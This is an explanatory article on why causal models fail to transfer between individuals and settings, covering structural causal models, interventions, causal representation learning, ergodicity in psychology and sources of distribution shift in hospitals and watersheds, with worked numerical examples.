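# Why causal models fail to transfer between individuals and settings, and what causal representation learning offers

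## Causal models, mechanisms and environments

A causal model is a mathematical description of how the quantities in a system influence one another. Like a purely statistical model, it describes which quantities tend to rise and fall together, but it can also be used to predict the effects of actions, such as paving the hillside above a river or stopping a patient's drug. Epidemiologists, economists, hydrologists and machine learning researchers build such models from data and expert knowledge.

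These models often fail in new settings. One that predicts river flow well in one watershed (the land that drains into a given river) can fail in the next valley, and one built on a hospital's records can fail at another hospital, although water and human bodies obey the same laws in both places. The most ambitious of several lines of research on this problem is causal representation learning, which aims to learn the causal variables and their relations from raw measurements such as images or sensor readings. Older methods start from a list of variables that an expert has drawn up.

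*Realization of Causal Representation Learning to Adjust Confounding Bias in Latent Space* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses simulated data for a watershed, the headwaters of the Root River in southeast Minnesota. The sixty simulated years of daily data come from SWAT, the Soil and Water Assessment Tool, which hydrologists use to generate synthetic records. The causal graph behind the simulation (a diagram with one node per variable and an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects) has ten nodes. Weather affects the snowpack and the water in the soil, and these affect surface runoff, which reaches the river fastest. Water also reaches the river more slowly through the soil and the groundwater. Keeping only the fast route leaves five variables: weather, snowpack, soil water, runoff and streamflow.

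A smaller example from medicine has three variables: how ill a patient is, whether the patient takes a drug, and whether the patient recovers. The severity of the illness influences both whether the doctor prescribes the drug and how likely the patient is to recover. The drug also influences recovery.

### Structural causal models

Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, define a structural causal model as a set of assignments, one per variable, together with a probability distribution over noise terms. Each assignment has the form

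Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ)

where PAᵢ stands for the direct causes of Xᵢ (its "parents" in the graph), fᵢ is a fixed function, and the noise term Uᵢ collects everything else that affects Xᵢ. For the shortened watershed model the assignments are:

| Assignment | Meaning |
|---|---|
| W := f₁(U₁) | Weather (precipitation and temperature) comes from outside the model |
| S := f₂(W, U₂) | Snowpack grows and melts with the weather |
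| M := f₃(W, U₃) | Soil water rises with rain and falls as the ground dries |
| R := f₄(S, M, U₄) | Meltwater and wet soil produce surface runoff |
| Q := f₅(R, U₅) | Runoff feeds the streamflow |

The sign := means that the equation has a direction, unlike an ordinary equation, which holds equally well with its sides swapped. More runoff raises the river, but pumping water into the river does not make more rain run off a hillside.

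Most work also assumes that the noise terms are independent of one another, meaning there are no hidden confounders (unmeasured variables that influence two or more of the measured ones). Strictly speaking, the shortened watershed model breaks this assumption. Wind and humidity affect evapotranspiration (the water that soil and plants lose to the air), which in SWAT's graph influences snowpack, soil water and runoff. Leaving evapotranspiration out makes the noise terms for those three variables dependent on one another.

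Where the assumption does hold, and the graph has no cycles, the joint distribution of all the variables splits into one factor per variable:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ | paᵢ)

For the watershed this gives p(w) p(s | w) p(m | w) p(r | s, m) p(q | r). Each factor is the probabilistic form of one assignment, and both are called mechanisms. The same distribution has many other factorisations, such as one that starts from streamflow and works back to the weather. These are mathematically correct, but their factors do not correspond to any process in the valley.

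### Observing and intervening

Observing that a variable has some value is different from setting it to that value. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation do(X = x) for setting X to x. To work out the effect, one replaces the assignment for X with the constant x and leaves every other assignment unchanged. On the graph, this removes all arrows into X.

The difference can be large. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are severely ill and half mildly ill. Doctors give the drug to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. With the drug, 60% of severe and 90% of mild patients recover; without it, 40% and 80% do. In the hospital's records, 66% of the patients who took the drug recovered, compared with 72% of those who did not. The drug looks harmful because most of the patients who take it are severely ill. Yet 75% of all patients would recover if doctors gave it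 to everybody, compared with 60% if they gave it to nobody.

With x for severity, t for treatment and y for recovery, the two calculations are

p(y | t) = Σₓ p(x | t) p(y | x, t)

p(y | do(t)) = Σₓ p(x) p(y | x, t)

The observational and interventional formulas use the same mechanism for recovery and differ only in the term that weights patients by severity of illness. The observational formula uses how common severe illness is among people who received a given treatment, while the interventional formula uses how common it is in the whole population.

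A structural causal model can also answer counterfactual questions, which are about what would have happened in a single case. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen work through a model in which Y := 3X + U, with U drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. If X is a dose and Y is a response, a patient who took a dose of 2 and had a response of 6.5 must have had a noise term of 0.5. That value is information about this particular patient, and it implies that their response to a dose of 1 would have been 3.5. For a stranger on a dose of 1, the model gives only a distribution around 3.

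### Environments and distribution shift

Ordinary machine learning rests on the assumption that data are independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d.: every data point comes from the same probability distribution, and no data point depends on another. Training then usually means empirical risk minimisation. Given m examples, one picks the predictor f with the smallest average error,

(1/m) Σᵢ loss(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))

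Statistical learning theory guarantees that, with enough data and a class of candidate predictors that is not too rich, error on new data from the same distribution will be close to error in training. The guarantee does not extend to data from a different distribution. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen give the example of a vision system that fails to recognise a cow on a beach because cows and beaches seldom appeared together in its training images.

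An environment is a source of data with its own distribution, such as a hospital, a watershed or a single patient. Distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution and the distribution in use. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) treats a change of environment as an intervention on one or more mechanisms, even if nobody intended it. The intervention can be hard, fixing a variable at a constant, or soft, changing a mechanism's function or its noise.

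A second hospital has the same mix of patients, but its doctors worry about side effects and reverse the prescribing pattern, giving the drug to 20% of severe cases and 80% of mild ones. This is a soft intervention on the mechanism for treatment. Patients respond as they did before, but now 84% of those on the drug recover, and 48% of those off it. A predictor that had seen only treatment and recovery at the first hospital would expect 66% and 72%, wrongly predicting that patients on the drug recover less often than those off it. The causal quantities are unchanged, since 75% of patients would recover if everybody took the drug and 60% if nobody did. If the second hospital also had sicker patients, an analyst could put the new p(x) into the interventional formula and keep the old p(y | x, t). These calculations depend on somebody having recorded severity.

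### Independent causal mechanisms

The second hospital was an easy case because one mechanism changed and the others stayed the same. According to the principle of independent causal mechanisms, the world generally works this way. Schölkopf and colleagues describe the process that generates a system's variables as composed of "autonomous modules that do not inform or influence each other". Changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged, and knowing one gives no information about another. In the watershed, a dry decade changes the distribution of weather but not how wet soil sheds water. The variables themselves can still be strongly related, as snowpack and streamflow are, even though the mechanisms that relate them can be changed separately.

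A standard illustration uses weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. Altitude affects temperature, and the two countries have different distributions of altitude, so their joint distributions of altitude and temperature also differ. But p(temperature | altitude) should be nearly the same in both, since it reflects the physics of air. The reverse factorisation, into p(temperature) and p(altitude | temperature), lacks this stability. By Bayes' rule, p(altitude | temperature) equals p(temperature | altitude) p(altitude) / p(temperature), so it depends on the distribution of altitude, as does p(temperature). The difference in terrain therefore changes both factors, and neither transfers from one country to the other.

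The idea is older than machine learning. *Causality for Machine Learning* (Schölkopf, 2019) traces it to the economist Trygve Haavelmo and to Herbert Simon. Haavelmo assumed in 1944 that changing one structural equation leaves the rest unchanged. A historian of economics attributes to Simon the criterion that the true causal order is the one that stays invariant under the right sort of intervention.

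Causal models can be expected to transfer if a new environment differs in only a few mechanisms, an added hypothesis that Schölkopf and colleagues call sparse mechanism shift. Most of the old model then still applies, and a modest amount of new data should be enough to correct the rest. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Moran and Aragam, 2025), a review for statisticians, describes it as "widely believed" that causal models give stable predictions across changing contexts. "Believed" is the right word, because the definition of a structural causal model keeps the other mechanisms fixed under an intervention but cannot guarantee that two real hospitals differ by only a few such interventions on variables the model contains. That claim has to be tested empirically.

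Some indirect evidence supports the principle. If X causes Y and the mechanisms carry no information about each other, then extra examples of X without the matching Y should not help to predict Y from X. Extra examples of Y without the matching X, however, may well help to predict X from Y. Schölkopf recounts that he and his co-authors made this prediction in 2011 and that a later meta-analysis of published benchmark studies confirmed it. The result supports the claim that mechanisms carry no information about each other, but it does not test whether a mechanism fitted in one place holds in another.

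### The programme of 2021

*Towards Causal Representation Learning* turned these ideas into a research programme. It expands Schölkopf's 2019 article and appeared in the *Proceedings of the IEEE* in May 2021 as *Toward Causal Representation Learning*. The paper first discusses two weaknesses of machine learning, poor robustness and poor reuse of mechanisms. Blur, a rotated object or an unfamiliar viewpoint can cause an accurate image classifier to make mistakes. Data augmentation and pre-training help, but the paper reports no consensus on how to solve the problem. On reuse, it draws a comparison with infants, who learn early that objects persist and behave consistently, and apply that knowledge to every new task. A model whose modules matched physical mechanisms could similarly handle a new task by adapting a few modules and keeping the rest.

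The paper then points to an obstacle in causal research itself. Most of that work "starts from the premise that the causal variables are given". In the watershed example somebody had already decided that snowpack and soil water were the things to model. A satellite image of the same valley has only pixels, and a hospital's database has scans, notes and monitor traces, with no column for how ill the patient really is. The authors define causal representation learning as "the discovery of high-level causal variables from low-level observations". Formally, the observations X come from a small number of unseen causal variables through an unknown nonlinear function G, now usually called the mixing function:

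X = G(S₁, …, Sₙ)

The task is to recover the variables S₁ to Sₙ, at least in part, along with the mechanisms that connect them. One of the paper's figures, in which a finger moves and a cube falls, shows why this might help with transfer. Only two causal variables change, the positions of the finger and the cube, but a great many pixels change with them. A change that is small and local in the right variables can therefore appear across much of the raw data.

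Li and colleagues credit the 2021 paper with the term "causal representation", though Schölkopf had already used "Causal Representation Learning" as a section heading in his 2019 article. Moran and Aragam trace the first explicit formulation of the mathematical problem, for linear models, to 2006 work by Silva and co-authors. They regard the modern field as factor analysis with neural networks and causal graphs added. Much of the work since 2021 has been on identifiability, the question of whether the right variables could be determined even with unlimited data. As recently as June 2026, *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* described earlier studies in the field as mostly theoretical.

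To show what causal models are supposed to add, Schölkopf and colleagues compare four types of model by the questions each can answer:

| Model | Predict on i.i.d. data | Predict under shift or intervention | Answer counterfactuals | Give physical insight | Learn from data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical (differential equations) | yes | yes | yes | yes | ? |
| Structural causal | yes | yes | yes | ? | ? |
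| Causal graph with probabilities | yes | yes | no | ? | ? |
| Statistical | yes | no | no | no | yes |

Physical models can do the most, but a human expert usually has to write them. Statistical models are easy to learn but hold only while conditions stay the same. Causal models sit in between, and the programme appeals because researchers hope to get much of what physics offers from data and fairly weak assumptions. The entries describe what a correct model of each type could do, so a "yes" under distribution shift is not evidence that a structural causal model fitted to real records will predict well elsewhere. The paper lists "compelling evidence" of better transfer on real-world tasks as work still to be done.

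They also consider the objection that one could train a huge model on data from so many environments that nothing is new to it. They concede that bigger models and datasets often do beat the benchmarks for generalisation, but answer that nobody can check in advance whether the training data were diverse enough, and that if they were not, the error under an unseen shift can be arbitrarily large. This is a fair point about guarantees, although a causal model with the wrong variables or a missing confounder has no guarantee either. It also does not show which approach does better on the shifts that actually occur in hospitals and rivers.

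Li and colleagues report that a hydrological model from one watershed performs poorly when applied directly to another, even when the two are close together and have very similar hydrology. Yet they note that the same physical laws govern how weather becomes streamflow everywhere, so it should be possible to build a structural model that works for any watershed. They attribute the poor transfer to conditions that nobody can measure, such as differences in land use and economic development. However, they cite the failure to motivate their method and don't measure its size in an experiment, and their explanation is only one of several possible ones.

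## How individualisation differs from generalisation

Li and colleagues distinguish individualisation, such as fitting a model to one particular patient, from generalisation, such as carrying a model from one watershed to the next. Their data consist of n samples from m individuals, where an individual can be a person or a watershed. G is a causal graph of the "general causal knowledge" about all of them, and Gᵢ and Gⱼ are the graphs for two different individuals, i and j. Individualisation "means finding Gⱼ compared to Gᵢ or G", and generalisation "means finding Gⱼ by given Gᵢ or G".

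This wording leaves a good deal open. Both tasks end with finding Gⱼ, so the whole difference rests on "compared to" and "by given", and neither definition mentions what data, if any, come from individual j. It is also unclear how much one individual's graph may differ from another's. Elsewhere Li and colleagues require each individual's graph to be a linear transformation of G, which suggests that everybody shares the same arrows and only the effects along them vary (mainly in speed, on their account). A workable restatement gives the tasks different inputs and outputs:

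| | Individualisation | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A reference model (G or Gᵢ) and outcome data from individual j | A reference model and at most a description of individual j |
| Output | How j's mechanisms differ from the reference | A model for j, ready to use |
| Example | Does this patient respond to the drug more weakly than most? | How will the river behave in a valley with no gauge? |

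The earlier dose-response model, Y := 3X + U, can serve as the general model. Individualisation is using one patient's responses to several doses to find that, for example, a slope of 2 fits that patient better than a slope of 3. Choosing a slope for a patient who has never taken the drug is generalisation, and nobody can check the choice until that patient's data start to come in. As the data accumulate, the task gradually changes from generalisation to individualisation.

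Li and colleagues think individualisation may have to wait until researchers solve generalisation, because of the risk of overfitting. A flexible model trained on few data from one individual will fit noise as if it were a feature of that individual, and a sound general model limits the size of this error.

### What a watershed and a patient need from others

According to Li and colleagues, a watershed differs from a patient only in that it can produce as many samples as a modeller needs. Sixty years of daily records from a watershed cover about 21,900 days, while a patient's file may hold a few dozen visits and record only one recovery from a given illness.

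Modelling a watershed with a long record requires little data from other watersheds. Data from neighbouring watersheds matter when predicting a river that has no record. But individualising a model for a patient still requires data from other patients, because those data supply the general model that a handful of personal measurements can then correct. Statistical methods that pull each person's estimate towards the group average do this formally.

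The contrast depends on the outcome as much as on the kind of individual. A sensor can record a person's heart rate hundreds of times in a short period, while a sixty-year river record may contain no extreme floods.

### Personalised effects are still averages

Statisticians use similar words for somewhat different tasks. In *Profile Matching for the Generalization and Personalization of Causal Inferences*, Cohn and Zubizarreta (2021) use a study of a treatment to estimate its average effect in a target population. They call this generalisation when everyone in the target population would have been eligible for the study, as when investigators extend a trial's result to the larger cohort its participants came from. They call it transportation when some people in the target population would not have been eligible, and give the example of using a study in one city to estimate an effect in another.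 In personalisation, everyone in the target population has the same measured characteristics as one person of interest.

Their method, profile matching, searches each treatment group for the largest subset whose average characteristics match a given profile. They apply it to opioid use and mental health, with one profile for the Appalachian United States and another for a hypothetical vulnerable patient. The calculation is the same for both. For the patient, it uses their characteristics but no record of how they responded to anything. The result is the average effect among people who resemble the patient, so this personalisation is a form of generalisation in Li and colleagues' terms.

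Cohn and Zubizarreta settle for an average because nobody can observe an individual effect directly. The effect of a drug on one patient is Y₁ − Y₀, where Y₁ is the patient's outcome with the drug and Y₀ the outcome without it, and only one of the two ever happens. Shalit, Johansson and Sontag (2016), in *Estimating individual treatment effect*, give the example of a diabetic patient and two medications. The records contain the patient's blood sugar under the medication they took, and never under the other. Researchers call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and they estimate averages instead:

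average treatment effect = E[Y₁ − Y₀]

conditional average treatment effect τ(x) = E[Y₁ − Y₀ | x]

Here E means the average over people, and x is a list of measured characteristics. Confusingly, Shalit and colleagues call τ(x) the "individual treatment effect" and give the other name in a footnote. *On the Distinction Between "Conditional Average Treatment Effects" (CATE) and "Individual Treatment Effects"* (Vegetabile, 2021) warns that this usage could hold back work on personalised treatment, since an individual's effect may differ in sign from the conditional average.

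In the hospital example, the drug's average effect is 15 percentage points, and its conditional average effect is 20 points for severe cases and 10 for mild ones. Of the severe cases, 60% recover with the drug and 40% without it. The drug may cure 20% of them and harm nobody, but it is equally possible that 60% would recover only with the drug and the other 40% only without it. A randomised trial of any size would produce the same two recovery rates either way, so it could not rule out that the drug harms 40% of severe patients despite its average benefit.

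Measuring more characteristics brings the conditional average effect closer to a person's own effect, but the two can still differ. *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom* (2026) compares them in a model where each person has a measured trait x and an unmeasured trait u. The conditional average effect for person i is τ + bxᵢ, where b is the difference between the measured trait's coefficients with and without treatment. The person's own effect also depends on uᵢ. If τ = 2, b = 1 and x = 1, the conditional average effect is 3, but someone whose unmeasured trait contributes −5 has an effect of −2.

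A structural causal model can fill in the outcome a patient would have had under a different treatment, but only by assumption. The equation Y := 3X + U, for example, assumes that every patient's response rises by three units per unit of dose. Giving one patient the drug in some weeks and withholding it in others comes closer to observing both outcomes directly. But this compares different weeks, so it works only if the patient's condition is otherwise stable and the drug's effect does not linger.

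### Opposite signs within and between people

With repeated measurements of one person, researchers can also compare how two variables relate within that person with how they relate across people. The two relations can have opposite signs. *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research* (Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus, 2018) uses an example from the psychologist Ellen Hamaker. Across people, faster typists make fewer mistakes because experienced typists are both faster and more accurate, but any one typist makes more mistakes when hurrying. *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control* describes the same reversal in psychological tasks more generally.

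With invented numbers for three typists, each measured at three speeds (in words per minute, with errors per 1,000 words):

| Typist | Slow | Usual | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 30 wpm, 16 errors | 40 wpm, 18 errors | 50 wpm, 20 errors |
| Intermediate | 50 wpm, 10 errors | 60 wpm, 12 errors | 70 wpm, 14 errors |
| Expert | 70 wpm, 4 errors | 80 wpm, 6 errors | 90 wpm, 8 errors |

Each typist makes 2 more errors for every 10 words per minute they speed up. But typists whose usual speed is 20 words per minute higher make 6 fewer errors. A regression line through all nine points falls by 2 errors for every 10 words per minute. An employer who relied on that line would expect the beginner to make 2 fewer errors if she sped up from 40 to 50 words per minute, when she would make 2 more.

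The mechanism is the same for all three typists except for one constant:

errors := 0.2 × speed + c

with c = 10 for the beginner, 0 for the intermediate typist and −10 for the expert. The constant reflects skill, which confounds the comparison between people just as severity did in the hospital. Individualisation here means finding c from a person's own typing. Generalisation to a fourth typist means estimating c beforehand, perhaps from years of experience.

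Hamaker gives a formula for how the two relations combine in a cross-section, meaning data on many people at one moment:

ρ = √(b₁b₂) ρ(between) + √((1 − b₁)(1 − b₂)) ρ(within)

ρ(between) is the correlation between people's averages, and ρ(within) is the correlation between their deviations from those averages. The weights depend on b₁ and b₂, the proportion of each variable's variance that comes from stable differences between people. In the typing example, these proportions are 0.8 for speed and 0.9 for errors. The correlation is −1 between typists and +1 within typists, so the formula gives −0.85 + 0.14 = −0.71.

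The weights on the within-person and between-person correlations need not add up to one, so the cross-sectional correlation can be weaker than the correlation at either level. In one of Hamaker's examples, two variables have a correlation of 0.8 within half the people and 0.2 within the other half, and the correlation between people's averages is 0.5. If stable differences between people account for 10% of the variance in one variable and 90% in the other, the cross-sectional correlation is 0.25.

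### Ergodicity

In 2004, the psychologist Peter Molenaar used ergodicity, a concept from thermodynamics, to turn this problem into a general challenge to his field. A process is ergodic if following one individual for a long time gives the same statistics as measuring many individuals once. *Studying Behaviour Change Mechanisms under Complexity* illustrates how odd this would be for people. If 20% of a population smokes, ergodicity would mean that everyone is a smoker for 20% of their life.

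Ergodicity requires stationarity (the statistics of each individual's process stay constant over time) and homogeneity (those statistics are the same for every individual). In *The new person-specific paradigm in psychology*, Molenaar and Campbell conclude that analyses of differences between people can be applied to an individual only in the rare cases where such conditions hold. When the conditions don't hold, researchers should study variation within people instead.

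Homogeneity is a very strict condition. Hamaker and Schuurman (2025), in *Ergodicity in psychology*, imagine a diary study in which everyone's anxiety falls by the same amount after a drink, although people who drink more are more anxious on average. The process is not ergodic because people's averages differ, even though the within-person relation is the same for everyone. The typists also fail the condition because their averages differ.

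Hamaker and Schuurman also describe a case based on a 1993 study of schoolchildren. After feeling in control of their work, some children put more effort into it, while others relaxed and put in less. If these patterns are causal, the two groups need different help. Both cases violate ergodicity, but a modeller can reuse the typists' slope for a new typist, whereas for a new child they would not know even the sign of the effect.

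### How far individuals depart from the group

Fisher and colleagues measured the discrepancy in six existing datasets, in which people had repeatedly reported their moods or worn heart monitors. They used each measurement both in that person's own time series and in a cross-section of everybody on one occasion. For nine pairs of variables, they calculated a correlation for each person and for each cross-section. The table gives the average correlation, with its standard deviation in brackets.

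| Participants | Pair of variables | Within each person | In each cross-section |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78 adults, 43 with anxiety or depression | Depressed mood, loss of pleasure | 0.47 (0.23) | 0.75 (0.07) |
| Same | Depressed mood, worry | 0.40 (0.22) | 0.71 (0.08) |
| Same | Fear, avoidance | 0.23 (0.23) | 0.46 (0.11) |
| 69 adults, 53 with post-traumatic stress or panic disorder | Heart rate, its variation with breathing | −0.35 (0.22) | −0.39 (0.08) |
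| 83 adults with personality disorders | Positive, negative mood | 0.05 (0.23) | 0.01 (0.09) |
| 63 adults in a depression trial | Positive, negative mood | −0.33 (0.28) | −0.26 (0.07) |
| 64 adults in a mindfulness trial | Positive, negative mood | −0.58 (0.21) | −0.50 (0.09) |
| 535 Dutch diary keepers | Positive, negative mood (low arousal) | −0.46 (0.21) | −0.66 (0.07) |
| Same | Positive, negative mood (high arousal) | −0.39 (0.22) | −0.43 (0.08) |

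By the researchers' count, the average correlations disagreed for five of the nine pairs. Individuals varied widely around these averages. The correlation between depressed mood and worry ranged from −0.11 in one person to 0.89 in another.

The main result is that correlations spread two to four times as widely across individuals as across cross-sections, with an average ratio of 2.84. The abstract calls this a ratio of variances, but the figures are ratios of standard deviations, so the variances differ by factors of roughly 4 to 16.

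Neither version of the ratio is a good measure of how much people differ. The spread across cross-sections reflects how much a group's correlation changes when researchers measure the same group again, and it would shrink in a larger group however varied its members were. In a group of 78 with a true correlation of 0.75, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 0.05, not far below the 0.07 in the table. After Hamaker and Ryan wrote to the journal about the study, Fisher, Jeronimus and Medaglia responded with *Reply to Hamaker and Ryan: Within-sample temporal instability in cross-sectional estimates*. "Temporal instability" describes this quantity better than "variation between people" does.

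The spread across individuals is stronger evidence. The 78 adults gave an average of 130 answers each, so chance would produce a standard deviation of about 0.07 in the first pair if the answers were independent. The actual figure was 0.23, or 0.22 after the researchers removed the carry-over from one answer to the next. Neuroscience News' *The Myth of the Average Brain* similarly reports that individual analyses of brain scans from more than 4,000 children often showed brain dynamics opposite to the group average, particularly in children who struggled with inhibitory control.

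All of these are correlations, however. A bad night's sleep can worsen both mood and worry, so the two can be correlated within one person even if neither causes the other.

### Replies to the ergodicity argument

Differences between individuals can be informative about variation within them, so *Statistics is not measurement* (2025) goes too far when it uses the ergodicity argument to call them "uninformative". Borsboom and Haslbeck (2024), in *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories*, accept that one generally cannot infer a within-person statistic directly from a between-person one. But they point out that researchers learned that smoking causes cancer largely by comparing different people. They propose that researchers instead write a theory as a formal model, derive the patterns it implies at both levels, and use data from both to narrow down the possible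 theories.

Experiments can estimate causal effects more directly. In *These Are Not the Effects You Are Looking for*, Rohrer and Murayama (2023) note that causal inference does not require within-person data, because an experiment that compares different people can reveal an average causal effect. If an experimenter asked a random half of a large group of typists to type 10 words per minute faster than usual, that half would make about 2 more errors on average. This is the correct within-person effect, even though each typist is measured only once. Among the schoolchildren, however, a similar experiment could find an average effect near zero because opposite responses cancel out. In *Experiments in Daily Life*, Neubauer, Koval and colleagues (2025) consider repeatedly randomising an intervention within each person. This can reveal within-person effects, but these do not always translate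 into differences between people.

Adolf and Fried, in *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*, object to treating ergodicity as all or nothing. Group results can still apply to individuals after researchers control for whatever makes the individuals differ or change over time, which they call "conditional equivalence". How many such factors there are, and whether the conclusions remain meaningful after controlling for them, depends on the phenomenon, the population and the time span. One number per person is enough for the typists, but for the schoolchildren researchers would have to find out why feeling in control motivates some of them and relaxes others.

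## What differs between two settings and blocks reuse

The typists differed only in the value of one constant, and the schoolchildren differed in the direction of an effect. Two hospitals or two watersheds can differ in many more ways, and the right correction depends on which part of the causal model has changed.

Machine learning researchers often classify such differences by their statistical form. If X is a model's inputs and Y is its target, covariate shift is a change in p(x) while p(y | x) stays the same, and concept shift is a change in p(y | x). Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* that the statistical form alone does not reveal the cause. They imagine a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and that fails at a second hospital. The inputs are distributed differently there, so investigators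 reweight the data, with little success. The model fails because the two hospitals use different monitors, which give different readings for the same patient, so the investigators should have calibrated the monitors instead.

A finer split helps to locate the cause. Let U be a background variable that nobody has measured, and let O be what the record shows, which may differ from the true values of X and Y. If U influences both X and Y, and X influences Y, the joint distribution is

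p(u) p(x | u) p(y | x, u) p(o | x, y)

| Obstacle | What changes | Repair in principle |
|---|---|---|
| Different input distribution | p(x) | Reweight the old data to match the new p(x) |
| Changed mechanism | p(y ∣ x, u), or the mechanism of another variable in the model | Re-estimate that term in the new setting |
| Different graph | The list of variables after the bar | Redraw the graph and estimate the new terms |
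| Unmeasured effect modifier | p(u), where U alters the effect of X | Measure U, or run an experiment in the new setting |
| Hidden confounder | p(u) or p(x ∣ u), where U influences X and Y | Measure U, or randomise X |
| Different measurement or coding | p(o ∣ x, y) | Calibrate the instruments or translate the codes |
| Inputs outside the earlier range | p(x), which now includes values absent from the old data | Collect new data, or rely on an equation known to hold there |

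### Inputs, mechanisms and graphs

Early Covid-19 statistics contain a large difference in inputs. Von Kügelgen, Gresele and Schölkopf (2020), in *Simpson's paradox in Covid-19 case fatality rates*, compared the share of confirmed cases that ended in death in China and Italy. In the reports available by 9 March 2020, Italy had the lower rate in every age group but the higher rate overall. Most of the Italian patients were 60 or older, while most of the Chinese patients were between 30 and 59. To estimate how Chinese patients would have fared at Italian rates, one keeps the Italian rate for each age a and averages over the Chinese ages:

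Σₐ p(a | China) p(death | a, Italy)

The Italian mechanism then changed too. From mid-March, Italy's death rates were higher than China's even after adjusting for age, around the time health care reportedly collapsed in parts of Italy. Reweighting the earlier figures by age could not have predicted this. However, a change in who got tested could have had a similar effect, since the rates are based only on confirmed cases.

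Diagnosing a disease from its symptoms means inferring a cause from its effects. Suppose a test is positive for 90% of people with a disease and 10% of people without it. In a clinic where half the patients have the disease, 90% of those who test positive have it. In a clinic where a tenth of patients have the disease, the figure is 50%, although the test works as before. Applying Bayes' rule with the new prevalence corrects the prediction, but not if the disease produces different symptoms in the new clinic or the test responds to them differently.

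A predictor can fail when only the mechanism for assigning treatment changes, as with the two hospitals that had opposite prescribing habits. Butler and colleagues consider a model that uses a biomarker and whether the patient takes donepezil, a drug for Alzheimer's symptoms, to predict severe dementia within two years. A model from a clinic that prescribes donepezil only for advanced symptoms raises false alarms at a clinic that prescribes it early. Mechanisms can also differ only in speed, as when one river responds to rain within hours and another takes days.

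When the graphs differ, a variable has different direct causes in the two settings. In the shortened watershed model, streamflow depends only on runoff, through p(q | r). If farmers in the next valley pump from the river in dry weather, the weather affects streamflow directly and the term becomes p(q | r, w). Better estimates of p(q | r) will not capture this direct effect. The distinction between a changed graph and a changed mechanism is partly a matter of convention, since one could draw the extra arrow for both valleys and set its effect to zero in the first. Mesinovic, Buhlan and Zhu (2025), in *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare*, also warn that a causal structure found at one resolution may not hold at another, because an effect between two brain regions can be made up of opposing effects between their parts.

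### An unmeasured variable

An effect modifier is a variable that changes the size of another variable's effect. Suppose two hospitals each run a randomised trial of a drug, and Y = (2 + U)X + noise, where Y is the outcome, X is the dose and U is the effect modifier. If U averages 1 at the first hospital and −1 at the second, the average effects per unit of dose are 3 and 1. Both trials are correct, but neither result applies to the other hospital. If U is the same for everyone within a hospital, as the quality of its nursing might be, no amount of data from that hospital alone can show that U changes the drug's effect.

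With a hidden confounder, the effect can be the same in both places while the estimates differ. Let

Y = 2X + 3U + noise

where X is a dose, Y is a recovery score, U is the patient's general fitness, which nobody has recorded, and the noise is unrelated to X and U. An analyst who fits a straight line to X and Y obtains the slope

cov(X, Y) / var(X) = 2 + 3 cov(X, U) / var(X)

At site A, doctors give higher doses to fitter patients, who tolerate the drug better, and cov(X, U)/var(X) is 0.5. At site B they give higher doses to frailer patients, and the ratio is −0.5. The fitted slopes are

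site A: 2 + 3 × 0.5 = 3.5

site B: 2 + 3 × (−0.5) = 0.5

although one more unit of the drug raises the score by 2 at both sites. A larger sample would only estimate the wrong numbers more precisely. The only term that differs between the sites is p(x | u), the doctors' prescribing. The distribution of doses can be identical, so checking the inputs at site B would give no warning.

The next table compares the mean squared error of four ways of predicting Y from X when X and U each have mean 0 and variance 1. The errors exclude the part due to the noise.

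| Prediction | Error at site A | Error at site B |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5X (fitted at A) | 6.75 | 15.75 |
| 0.5X (fitted at B) | 15.75 | 6.75 |
| 2X (true effect) | 9 | 9 |
| 0 (average outcome, ignoring the dose) | 19 | 7 |

At site B, the model from site A predicts much worse than a model that ignores the dose. Predicting with the true effect gives the same error at both sites, but the slope fitted at each site predicts better there. At site B, even the true effect predicts worse than ignoring the dose. Predictive accuracy at one site is therefore a poor test of whether a slope is causal.

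If all the variables are normally distributed, records of X and Y also cannot distinguish a hidden confounder from a changed mechanism. The data would look the same if there were no confounder and the drug's effect really were 3.5 at site A and 0.5 at site B. Yet the two explanations imply different benefits from raising the dose at site B. Randomising the dose would separate them, because it makes cov(X, U) zero. Refitting the line to site B's records would give a slope of 0.5 in either case. That slope is good for forecasting recovery under current prescribing, but if fitness is the confounder, it understates by three quarters the benefit of raising the dose.

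The way patients enter a dataset can also create a misleading association. In an example from Butler and colleagues, heart failure and severe asthma are unrelated in the population, but both lead to hospital admission. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of people have each condition and a hospital admits only people with at least one. Every admitted patient without asthma then has heart failure, compared with 20% of those with asthma, so asthma appears to protect against heart failure. At a hospital that admits everybody, the association disappears.

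Butler and colleagues suggest weighting each patient by one over their probability of admission, which requires data on people the hospital turned away. Weighting fails in the extreme version above because the strict hospital admits only people with at least one of the conditions, so it has no patients to represent people with neither. The analyst would have to know from another source that the two conditions are unrelated.

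### Measurement and range

Medical records contain many quantities that have the same name but were measured or defined differently. Butler and colleagues mention body mass index, which some clinics measure and others ask patients to report, and the Glasgow coma scale, on which two assessors can score the same patient differently. Definitions also change over time. The current criteria for sepsis are based on failing organs, while the previous ones were based on signs of inflammation. Covid-19 had no diagnosis code of its own until April 2020, so hospitals recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress. An analyst can work out a conversion if some patients have both kinds of measurement, but no conversion exists if the old records lack what the new definition requires.

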